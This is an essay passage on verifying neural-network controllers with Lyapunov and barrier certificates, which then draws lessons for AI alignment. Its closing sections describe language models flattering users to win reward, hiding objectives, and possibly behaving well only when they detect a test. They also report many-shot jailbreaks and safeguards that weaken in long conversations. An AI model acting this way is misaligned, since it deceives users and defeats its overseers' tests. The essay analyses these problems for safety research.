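Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperlyve*, use the fact that a V made of ReLUs consists of flat pieces. Their program finds every piece, checks that V is positive at the corners, and checks the decrease on each piece, where the slope of V is constant. They also prove that verifying such a V is co-NP-complete, so every known method takes exponential time in the worst case.

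### Barrier functions

Sometimes an engineer doesn't need the state to approach a target, only to stay out of trouble, for example away from a wall. A barrier function h is zero or positive exactly at the safe states, and at each of them it satisfies

dh/dt ≥ −αh

for some positive number α. Although h may fall, it can't fall faster than exponential decay at rate α, so it never becomes negative. If every safe state has some permitted input that satisfies the inequality, h is a control barrier function. A safety filter can then take the output of any controller and change it as little as the inequality requires.

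Suppose the plant is dx/dt = x + u, where the force u has magnitude at most 1, and the safe states are those within 0.9 of zero. With h = 0.81 − x² and α = 1, the filter allows every permitted input at x = 0.2. At x = 0.5 it limits an outward push to 0.06, and at x = 0.7 it requires an inward push of at least 0.47. If the safe states were instead those within 2 of zero, 4 − x² would not be a control barrier function, because no permitted input can keep the state from moving past 2.

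The choice of α affects how well the plant performs. Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers*, simulated a robot that had to reach a goal past three obstacles. A conventional filter with α = 0.1 restricted the robot so much that it never arrived, while one with α = 10 let it through. Zhao and colleagues then trained the controller together with a network that sets α for each state. This version satisfied every constraint and changed the requested inputs about 40% less, in mean squared terms, than the filter with α = 10. A network trained only with a penalty for violations broke the constraints in 2.7% of the test cases. Zhao and colleagues' method requires a valid h, however, and finding one is often the hard part.

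If h is a network, a solver has to check it. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) presents a way to check much larger networks than earlier solvers could handle.

### What the solvers have proved

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, obtained some of the largest certified regions. They add up the state's distance from the target over its whole future trajectory. This total is finite if the state converges fast enough and infinite if it never converges. Rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the total is a Lyapunov function that reaches 1 exactly at the edge of the region from which the plant recovers.

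Their program trains V to resemble this function and draws its training states from both sides of the estimated edge. For a pole balanced on a cart, the region it found filled less than 1% of the training box, so nearly all random samples would have missed it. With random sampling, none of the trained controllers passed even a simulation test.

The table gives their results and those of Yarbrough and colleagues:

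| Source | Plant | State variables | Result | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, 2025 | Pendulum with a strong motor | 2 | near-convergence from an area of about 2,900 | 4 seconds |
| Li and colleagues, 2025 | Pole on a cart | 4 | near-convergence from a volume of about 306 | 21 hours |
| Li and colleagues, 2025 | Quadrotor moving in a plane | 6 | the state never leaves a certain set | 58 hours |
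| Li and colleagues, 2025 | Quadrotor in three dimensions | 12 | no proof, only simulations | none |
| Yarbrough and colleagues | Robot arm with two links | 4 | V falls throughout a box | 143 seconds |
| Yarbrough and colleagues | Epidemic on a network, no controller | 10 | V falls throughout a box | 3 seconds |

For the pole on a cart, the volume was more than 300 times the previous best. For plants with two state variables, α,β-CROWN took about four seconds, whereas dReal, the solver that most earlier papers used, took between two minutes and eleven hours. In *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026), verification for an inverted pendulum took less than a second on an ordinary processor.

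The number of state variables is still the main obstacle for controlled plants. Sanner and Slotine's grid of neurons grew exponentially with that number. Modern networks avoid this growth, but the solver still has to cover the whole region. For the quadrotor in three dimensions, more than a million simulated trajectories all reached the target, yet a longer search often found states where V rose. The simulations are good evidence that the controller usually works, but those states show that V was not a valid certificate for it.

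Yarbrough and colleagues count the whole box as certified, which overstates their result. For the robot arm, the box contains joint angles up to 22.5 degrees and speeds up to 0.39 radians per second. An arm at 22.5 degrees that is still moving outward immediately leaves the box, whatever the controller does, and the three tests don't cover what happens outside it. The tests guarantee convergence only when the arm starts in a level set of V that fits inside the box, as in Ledesma Martin and Pauli's method. Yarbrough and colleagues don't report how large that set is.

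### From the model to the plant

These proofs usually cover a fixed controller on a known model in a bounded region. They also assume that the controller measures the state exactly. The model can differ substantially from the plant. Ledesma Martin and Pauli's solver checked a pendulum that moves in steps of 0.05 seconds, with constant speed and acceleration during each step. A real pendulum moving at 12 radians per second turns 34 degrees in that time, and the torque from gravity changes as it turns.

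A benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) replaces the equations of a quadrotor with a network trained to imitate them, so a proof applies to that network rather than to the original equations. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) gives a method for learning controllers from recorded data instead of a known model. In a simulated example, a solver verified such a controller for keeping an iron ball at a fixed height, again over a bounded set.

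A solver can allow for errors in the model if the engineer can put a bound on their size. It treats the error as a disturbance, which is an extra variable, and checks every combination of state and disturbance. This makes the solver's task larger. The tutorial by Li and colleagues gives conditions under which the state stays in a certified set despite the disturbance.

Proofs of this kind can also contain mistakes. Li and colleagues point out in their 2025 paper that the controllers of Chang, Roohi and Gao need not apply the exact input that holds the plant at the target. If they don't, the target isn't an equilibrium and the guarantee of convergence is unsound. For example, if a controller for dx/dt = x + u applies −2x + 0.05, the state comes to rest at 0.05 instead of zero. A solver that leaves out all states within 0.1 of zero would miss this error. Li and colleagues avoid the problem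 by building the correct input into the network.

### Learning during flight

A certificate for a frozen controller doesn't cover wind that the model leaves out. In *Neural Barriers*, Pan, Catellani and colleagues (2026) combine a known model of a small quadrotor with a network that learns, during flight, the difference between the model's predictions and the measured motion. The network retrains in the background on up to a minute of recent data, while a safety filter uses the latest version to correct the controller 100 times a second.

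The filter also needs an estimate of the network's error, which the program computes using a technique called conformal prediction. It compares the network's predictions with fresh data and finds a margin that about 90% of recent errors fall within, giving the newest errors the most weight. The filter then enforces the barrier inequality for every d within that margin. As the network improves, the margin shrinks and the quadrotor can fly closer to obstacles. A 2025 version by members of the same group had no such margin and broke its safety limits because training lagged behind.

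In the flight tests, a 38-gram quadrotor flew a figure of eight past two obstacles in a wind of 7.6 metres per second. It had to stay at least a metre from the centre of each:

| Safety filter | Time inside the one-metre limit | Average distance from the limit (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Wide margin, no learned model | 0.06% | 0.27 |
| Adaptive, three unknown constants | 53% | 0.06 |
| Network, first trained after 4 seconds of data | 1.4% | 0.18 |
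| Network, first trained after 20 seconds of data | 0.4% | 0.16 |

With learning, the quadrotor flew closer to the obstacles but broke the limit more often than it did using the filter without a learned model. The adaptive filter descends from the designs of the 1990s and assumes that d consists of known functions multiplied by unknown constants. With only three constants, it could not represent the wind from the fans, so it is a crude test of that approach, which Sanner and Slotine had used with thousands of neurons.

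The flights also didn't use the margin for which Pan and colleagues offer a proof. That margin is

½(Lₕlₕ + Lₜlₜ) + (Lₕ + 2)q,

where q is the error in predicting the state. Lₜ and Lₕ limit how sharply the true and the learned d vary with the state, and lₜ and lₕ limit how fast the real and predicted states move. In one simulation, this margin kept the robot 1.1 metres from an obstacle on average, compared with 0.16 metres for an approximation that estimates d from successive measurements. They used the approximation in flight.

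The proof has another gap. It compares predicted and real trajectories over a full second, but the algorithm measures q over one sampling step, which was a hundredth of a second in the simulations. If the learned acceleration is wrong by 1 m/s², the predicted speed is wrong by only 0.01 m/s after one step. The formula then covers the error only if its other terms happen to be large enough. The 90% also applies to each moment separately, so even a correct margin could fail ten times a second on average.

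Pan and colleagues make different assumptions from the theorists of the 1990s. Lewis and colleagues' theorem required limits on the ideal weights and on the approximation error, which nobody could measure. Pan and colleagues measure the network's recent errors instead and allow all its weights to adapt. But they assume that recent errors are a good guide to the next one, which can be false in a sudden gust, and their proof requires a limit on how sharply the unknown d varies. That limit is about as hard to obtain as Sanner and Slotine's upper limit on |f|.

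The older theorems guaranteed that the tracking error and the weights would stay bounded as long as the theorems' assumptions held. Pan and colleagues show only that the quadrotor will probably keep its distance. Neither approach covers fast dynamics that are missing from the measured state, such as motor lag.

### Was the older work forgotten?

Neural Lyapunov functions are much older than the papers that made them popular. In 1993 Long and Bayoumi published *Feedback stabilization: control Lyapunov functions modelled by neural networks*. A control Lyapunov function is a function whose value some input can lower at every state except the target. A year later Danil Prokhorov proposed a "Lyapunov machine" to analyse the stability of nonlinear systems. In 1995 Yu and Annaswamy trained a controller on the Lyapunov condition at sampled states, which is another part of the current method.

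The solver was the main addition. *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks* (2020) calls earlier ways of constructing neural Lyapunov functions "formally unsound" because they relied on simulation and numerical optimisation. Gao, who wrote the 2019 paper with two others, had helped create the dReal solver in 2013.

Recent authors seldom cite the work of the 1990s. Yarbrough and colleagues list 70 references, including mathematics from as early as 1959, but the oldest reference on neural Lyapunov functions is from 2006. Ledesma Martin and Pauli cite nothing from before 2009, and Pan and colleagues nothing from before 2002. *A constrained symbolic regression approach for Lyapunov function discovery* (2026) cites work on neural Lyapunov functions from 2005 and 2006. *Learning Morse Lyapunov functions through invertible neural networks* (2026) credits a 2019 paper by Kolter and Manek with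 propelling the field.

There are exceptions. *LyZNet* (2024), which presents a software tool for learning and verifying Lyapunov functions, cites both Prokhorov and the paper on control Lyapunov functions. The first reference in Zhao and colleagues is the 1992 survey *Neural networks for control systems* by Hunt and colleagues, though it is cited only for a general remark that networks can represent complicated controllers. These papers are a small sample, but they suggest that the older work has become obscure among people who compute certificates. Adaptive control theorists have continued to discuss it, as the historical survey by Annaswamy and Fradkov shows.

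Many of the ideas have survived, with or without their history:

| Older result | What became of it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sector bounds and matrix inequalities | carried on | Newton and Papachristodoulou describe many recent training methods that use them |
| Adaptation of unknown constants | carried on | Slotine co-wrote a 2020 paper on adaptive barrier functions, which Pan and colleagues cite |
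| Networks as Lyapunov functions | reappeared, mostly without citation | *LyZNet* cites the precedents, Yarbrough and colleagues do not |
| Training a controller to lower a fixed quadratic V | reappeared without citation | Ledesma Martin and Pauli use it as a baseline |
| Letting a learner take only actions that a Lyapunov function allows | reappeared without citation | Zhao and colleagues filter inputs in a similar way and do not cite Perkins and Barto |
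| Persistent excitation | dropped | Pan and colleagues wait for a set amount of data but do not test how informative it is |
| Certifying a whole range of weights | dropped | Yarbrough and colleagues and Ledesma Martin and Pauli certify one set of weights |
| Stability despite unmodelled dynamics | dropped | both of these papers take the model as exact |

Researchers can arrive at an idea without having read the original work, so the table doesn't show who influenced whom. For example, Pan and colleagues penalize the size of the weights, which is the counterpart of the leak in σ-modification, and cite a machine learning paper for it.

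The quadratic baseline shows that the older designs can still compete. For this baseline, Ledesma Martin and Pauli fix V = xᵀPx and train only the controller, which is essentially what Yu and Annaswamy did. On the pendulum, the certified area was two and a half times as large with the neural V as with the quadratic V. On their other plant, a vehicle following a circular path, the certified area was more than twice as large with the quadratic V as with the best neural V, once the program had enlarged the region.

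Some of the neglect is reasonable, since a frozen controller needs neither a leak nor persistent excitation while it runs. But freezing the weights does not remove unmodelled dynamics. Changing the 2s in the two-neuron controller to 20s makes it apply u = −20x to small deviations. On the model dx/dt = x + u, V = x² then falls faster near the target, and a solver can again certify starting points up to 0.99 from zero.

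Suppose the actuator has the two unmodelled 0.1-second lags from the drift example, where the loop was unstable for any gain above 16.2. The state then keeps swinging between about 0.07 and −0.07 every 0.7 seconds. An engineer who knows about the lags can add them to the model, but the solver then has to cover three state variables instead of one.

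## Which of these results bear on AI alignment

Some AI safety researchers want certificates like those for pendulums and quadrotors, but for AI systems that write software, give medical advice or run power grids. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out the idea most fully, in a design with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or at least puts a sound upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. For a verified pendulum controller, these parts are the equations of motion, the requirement to reach the upright position, and the solver.

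Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide. They put world models that engineers write by hand, such as those for aircraft controllers, at level 4 or 5 out of 5. This seems generous, because the designer in Rohrs's example also wrote the model 2/(s + 1) by hand, and it left out the dynamics that made the loop unstable. Their better argument is that a handwritten model shows what its author assumed, so others can find the mistakes.

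One argument against relying on tests is that testers can miss serious failures. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, but users got around its safeguards within a day. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark says the law should forbid artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds, just as it forbids the sale of drugs without them.

Such a bound can weaken quickly over time. If the world model has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong at each step, a proof of safety justifies about 90% confidence over 100 steps but only about 37% over 1,000.

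### A safety filter for conversations

*Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) applies control theory more directly. It treats a chatbot and its user as a closed loop, because each responds to what the other just did. In the paper's example, a child asks for help preparing food. Telling the child to get a bowl is harmless at that moment, but the child may later put a metal bowl in the microwave. A safe chatbot specifies a microwave-safe bowl from the start.

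Bajcsy and Fisac's safety filter for chatbots resembles the Simplex architecture. A monitor checks whether a cautious fallback policy could still keep the user safe after the chatbot's proposed answer, and replaces the answer if not. They prove that with this filter, the interaction between user and chatbot stays out of a set of failure states whatever the chatbot proposes, as long as the user's actions stay within a predicted range.

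However, the theorem defines failure by the AI's own assessment. A chatbot that fails to notice a user's distress can satisfy the theorem while causing harm, and Bajcsy and Fisac acknowledge that some harms are hard for a chatbot to detect. The monitor must also predict correctly whether the fallback would work. The obvious fallback for a chatbot is to stop answering, which doesn't help a child who has already switched on the microwave. When Bajcsy and Fisac wrote, engineers had built such filters only for physical systems with a few well-understood state variables.

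### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £59 million on a programme that Dalrymple launched, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. The original plan was to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. The programme's founders hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verifying "gatekeeper".

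The programme has since cancelled a call for teams to develop specialised machine learning. In an interview published by ARIA (2025), Dalrymple said that ARIA would probably have selected no team, because it now expected many of the needed capabilities to arrive anyway. ARIA later cancelled a second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. Eight new projects share £22 million to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure.

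Nora Ammann, who took over as director, writes in the programme's May 2026 thesis that AI had advanced faster than expected and that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely (Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*). The programme therefore moved £18 million from machine learning to tools for modelling and proof. It ends in 2027.

These reasons don't rule out guarantees for physical systems, and the programme still hopes to return to them. But it has moved its main demonstrations to software, where engineers come closest to having an exact plant model because a program's text largely determines what it does.

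### Objections and replies

Dickson (2024) objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs are about symbols, not the world. Engineers verified the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but their proof covered only errors in the code. By Dickson's figures, about half of all Mars missions have failed and software accounts for about a fifth of the risk, so perfect software would reduce the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%.

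Dickson also doubts that anyone can model the threats that matter most. A leading simulation in 2022 covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time, but a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even a valid proof may not help someone using a chatbot over the internet, because the user can't check that the proof describes the system that is answering.

In *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), Ammann argues that a model must be sound but doesn't have to be exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be correct without predicting the exact temperature. Robust control relies on the same idea. Martínez Suñé, who now works on the ARIA programme, adds that the approach doesn't require a failure rate of zero, since a specification can allow a stated probability of harm.

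Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the 2024 paper, replied to Dickson that engineers don't have to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design systems to be verifiable. Omohundro's main aim is to protect infrastructure against AI attacks, which is much narrower than proving that an AI will behave well. Dalrymple and colleagues also include some narrow goals, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Proving this requires a list of pathogens but no simulation of a human body.

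One commenter, unconvinced by the replies, called it "risible" to claim that sound models could also be informative, and added that monitoring a system would be pointless if its guarantee were real. The remark about monitoring is mistaken, because every guarantee in control theory depends on assumptions about the plant, and a monitor can detect when some of them fail.

Another commenter raised a more serious problem by asking how anyone could construct a sound model of human psychology. In robust control, a sector bound that allows for a disconnected network can't be used to prove that the network stabilises an unstable plant. Similarly, if the set of possible users includes someone who reacts to every answer in the most harmful way, no useful answer will pass a safety test that covers every user in the set.

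In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds welcomes verified software but says it can't replace work on AI safety. Omohundro's narrower aim of secure infrastructure is compatible with this view, because such infrastructure would limit the damage a misaligned AI could do but wouldn't make the AI aligned.

### A learned model can mislead after the policy changes

Advocates of guaranteed safety draw on control theory's achievements, but its failures may be at least as useful to alignment researchers. The comparisons below are inferences unless attributed to a named author.

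In iterative redesign, a new controller could perform badly because it excited dynamics that were barely present in the data used to build the model. A similar problem arises when developers train a language model using a reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people will prefer. The language model is trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, and these can differ greatly from the answers people originally judged.

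For example, let f be the amount of flattery in an answer, and suppose that people's approval is 2f − f², so they like a little flattery but dislike too much of it. If the answers in the data have f between 0 and 0.2, a reward model of 1.8f is never wrong by more than 0.01 on those answers. But it always gives a higher score for more flattery. At f = 2 the score is 3.6, while people's approval has fallen to zero.

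Dalrymple and colleagues describe the general problem as Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because it flattered users too much. The company said that a new reward signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. The update had looked good in OpenAI's standard evaluations. This is clear evidence of a poor proxy, but it doesn't necessarily show that a reward model became inaccurate as the policy changed.

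Control engineers partly remedied this problem by taking small steps, and they could measure how large a step was safe. Developers of language models also limit how far training moves a model from its starting point, but they have no comparable measurement of how far is safe. The reward score keeps rising even after the model has moved too far, so developers can't use it to tell when to stop. They need people to judge the model's new answers, and those people must be able to judge them correctly.

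### Small errors don't show what a system has learned

The theorems for neural robot controllers bounded the tracking error even if the network's weights stayed far from the ideal ones. Gaudio and colleagues point out a close parallel with regret in machine learning, which is a learner's total loss minus that of the best fixed choice of parameters. A Lyapunov proof bounds a similar total, the squared error summed over the run. A small total means the learner made few large errors on the data it received, but those data may not determine the parameters.

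Suppose developers reward a language model for correct answers, but the user already believes the correct answer in every training example. A model that states the truth then gets the same reward as one that repeats the user's belief. More examples of this kind wouldn't help, because the data lack the excitation needed to tell the two rules apart. The developers need cases in which the user is wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues cite a related theoretical result, that most kinds of data don't determine a person's reward function even in unlimited quantity.

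In a 2025 experiment, researchers at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit errors in reward models. Four teams then tried to discover the objective. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, failed. With only four teams, this is weak evidence about success rates, but it shows that an objective can be hard to infer from behaviour alone.

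Wrong weights are also more dangerous in a language model with fixed weights than in a robot arm that keeps its feedback loop and goes on learning. Correct learning is harder to define for a language model too, because very different weights could produce equally good behaviour, whereas the arm's network had a definite function to learn.

### Long good behaviour can be weak evidence

Parameter drift brought the scalar loop close to instability while its error was still shrinking. AI developers face a similar problem when they infer safety from a long record of ordinary use.

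Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without an intervention, and say its failure rate is then probably below one per million miles. This is a little optimistic, because a car that fails once per million miles on average has a 37% chance of covering a million miles without a failure. The 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is three per million miles. Dalrymple and colleagues also warn that other drivers may become more aggressive once they get used to such cars, so the record would no longer reflect current driving conditions.

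Language models may also recognise a test. Needham and colleagues reported in 2025 that leading models could distinguish evaluation transcripts from transcripts of real use much better than chance, though not as well as people could. This doesn't show that the models behaved differently when tested, but if a model did, more tests that it could recognise would not reveal the difference.

The analogy with parameter drift is imperfect because a language model's weights usually stay fixed in use. Unlike the scalar loop, the model doesn't move closer to failure just by running longer, but it may fail when new users or tasks supply inputs unlike those in the record. Control engineers could calculate whether an input was varied enough to identify a plant's parameters. Red-teaming, in which testers search for inputs that cause bad behaviour, serves a similar purpose, but nobody has an equivalent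 calculation for the variety of human requests.

### Fixed weights don't fix behaviour

Ford's frozen networks could still adapt because they had a memory. Language models adapt in a similar way through in-context learning, in which examples and instructions in the current conversation change how the model responds. Bajcsy and Fisac represent this mathematically by giving their AI an internal state, such as a summary of the conversation, that changes with every exchange.

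Anthropic showed in 2024 that a prompt containing hundreds of invented conversations where an assistant complies with harmful requests could make a model comply too. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. It said ChatGPT might correctly refer a suicidal user to a hotline at first, but after many messages give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

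Ford trained its networks on chosen families of plants, so the engineers knew what the networks were supposed to adapt to. Developers of general-purpose language models have no comparable list of what their models will have to adapt to. The aviation regulators' distinction between "learned" and "learning" systems therefore fits language models poorly. If an AI agent keeps notes and reads them in later sessions, approving its weights doesn't cover everything it may do after months of note-taking. However, its operators can return the agent to a state they have tested by erasing its notes and the conversation.

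### A proof moves the risk into its assumptions

The 1980 theorems were correct, but Rohrs's plant did not satisfy their assumptions. Ammann draws much the same lesson for AI in the 2026 thesis, arguing that as machines take over finding and checking proofs, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people must then examine carefully.

A proof about one program also establishes little about the rest of the world. A commenter on Dickson's article imagines a program that sends a series of ordinary requests to a database on the internet and happens to trigger an unknown bug. The program may do exactly what its specification allows. To rule out the damage, the specification would have to describe every system that the program might affect.

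Control engineers could often repair a false assumption once they found it, for example by adding a missing lag to their model of the system. For a language model, the doubtful assumption may be the definition of harm. No instrument measures the error in that definition, and people may disagree about which definition is correct.

### What cheap proofs change

In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that its Claude model worked largely autonomously for 11 days, wrote 13 million lines in the proof language Lean and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had spent several years leading a project to do the same. He explains in a blog post, Xena's *FLT* (2026), that the proof follows a 1995 account of Andrew Wiles's argument, so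 the achievement was formalising known mathematics.

People can trust the result without reading all 13 million lines, because Lean checked every step and the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. Anthropic reports that a separate program also confirmed that the statement of the theorem matched the one in Lean's main mathematical library. This check matters because an AI could otherwise prove a slightly different theorem. Omohundro proposes the same approach for safety, in which an untrusted AI would supply a design with a proof, and people would use the design only if a trusted checker accepted the proof.

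If proofs become easy to produce, they could fill some of the gaps in control theory, such as the missing Lyapunov proof for part of NASA's rocket controller. Designers could also repeat a proof with an extra lag, a slower actuator or a larger disturbance to learn which assumptions the result depends on. This might be more useful than a single proof under convenient assumptions.

Even if proofs become easier to produce, their assumptions still have to hold. The theorems of 1980 were true, but Rohrs's plant went unstable because it violated their assumptions, and checking the proofs in Lean would not have changed that. The robot controller of Lewis and colleagues would still have needed a bound on its ideal weights. Alignment also lacks an agreed statement of what to prove. Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line to state, and mathematicians agree on what it means, whereas no proof library contains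 an agreed definition of "does not harm the user".

In 2024, Dickson expected AI to help prove theorems but doubted that it would soon help much with modelling and specification. Omohundro cited experts who expected AI to reach the level of a human PhD at theorem proving by 2026. The Fermat proof supports both predictions about theorem proving, but it doesn't settle their disagreement about modelling.

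### What control engineers had that alignment researchers lack

Control engineers usually had a plant model, even if it was incomplete. For an AI that deals with the public, the plant includes its users and everyone else its actions affect. Dalrymple and colleagues propose to describe people by sets of possible behaviours. They also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, a sufficiently accurate model of the world must be possible.

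Adaptive controllers often track well even when their parameter estimates are badly wrong, which is a reason to doubt this argument. A capable AI might likewise succeed by trying things and correcting its mistakes, without a model accurate enough to support a proof. Even if it had such a model, people might not be able to extract or check it.

Control engineers also had an error signal, such as a robot's distance from its desired position, whereas alignment researchers have no agreed measure of how far an AI's behavior is from what people want. Bajcsy and Fisac narrow the problem by separating values, which the AI should promote, from critical needs, which it must never violate. A barrier function narrows it in a similar way, but both approaches still need someone to specify which states are dangerous. Bajcsy and Fisac suggest basing that decision on sources such as explicit rules, a model's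 common sense, and feedback from individual users.

Dalrymple and colleagues add that it should be possible to satisfy a safety specification completely, so that the AI has no reason to keep optimising. A dead zone has a similar effect in adaptive control, but a badly chosen one can block useful learning, as happened on the F-15.

Finally, a language model, unlike a robot arm or a chemical reactor, may be able to detect that it is being tested, and it could in principle behave well only during tests. Dalrymple and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer proofs, and it is a good one, because a proof that covers every input also covers the inputs on which a model would behave differently. But leading language models have many billions of parameters, and so far solvers have produced such proofs only for much smaller systems, such as the pendulum controller, which has 177.
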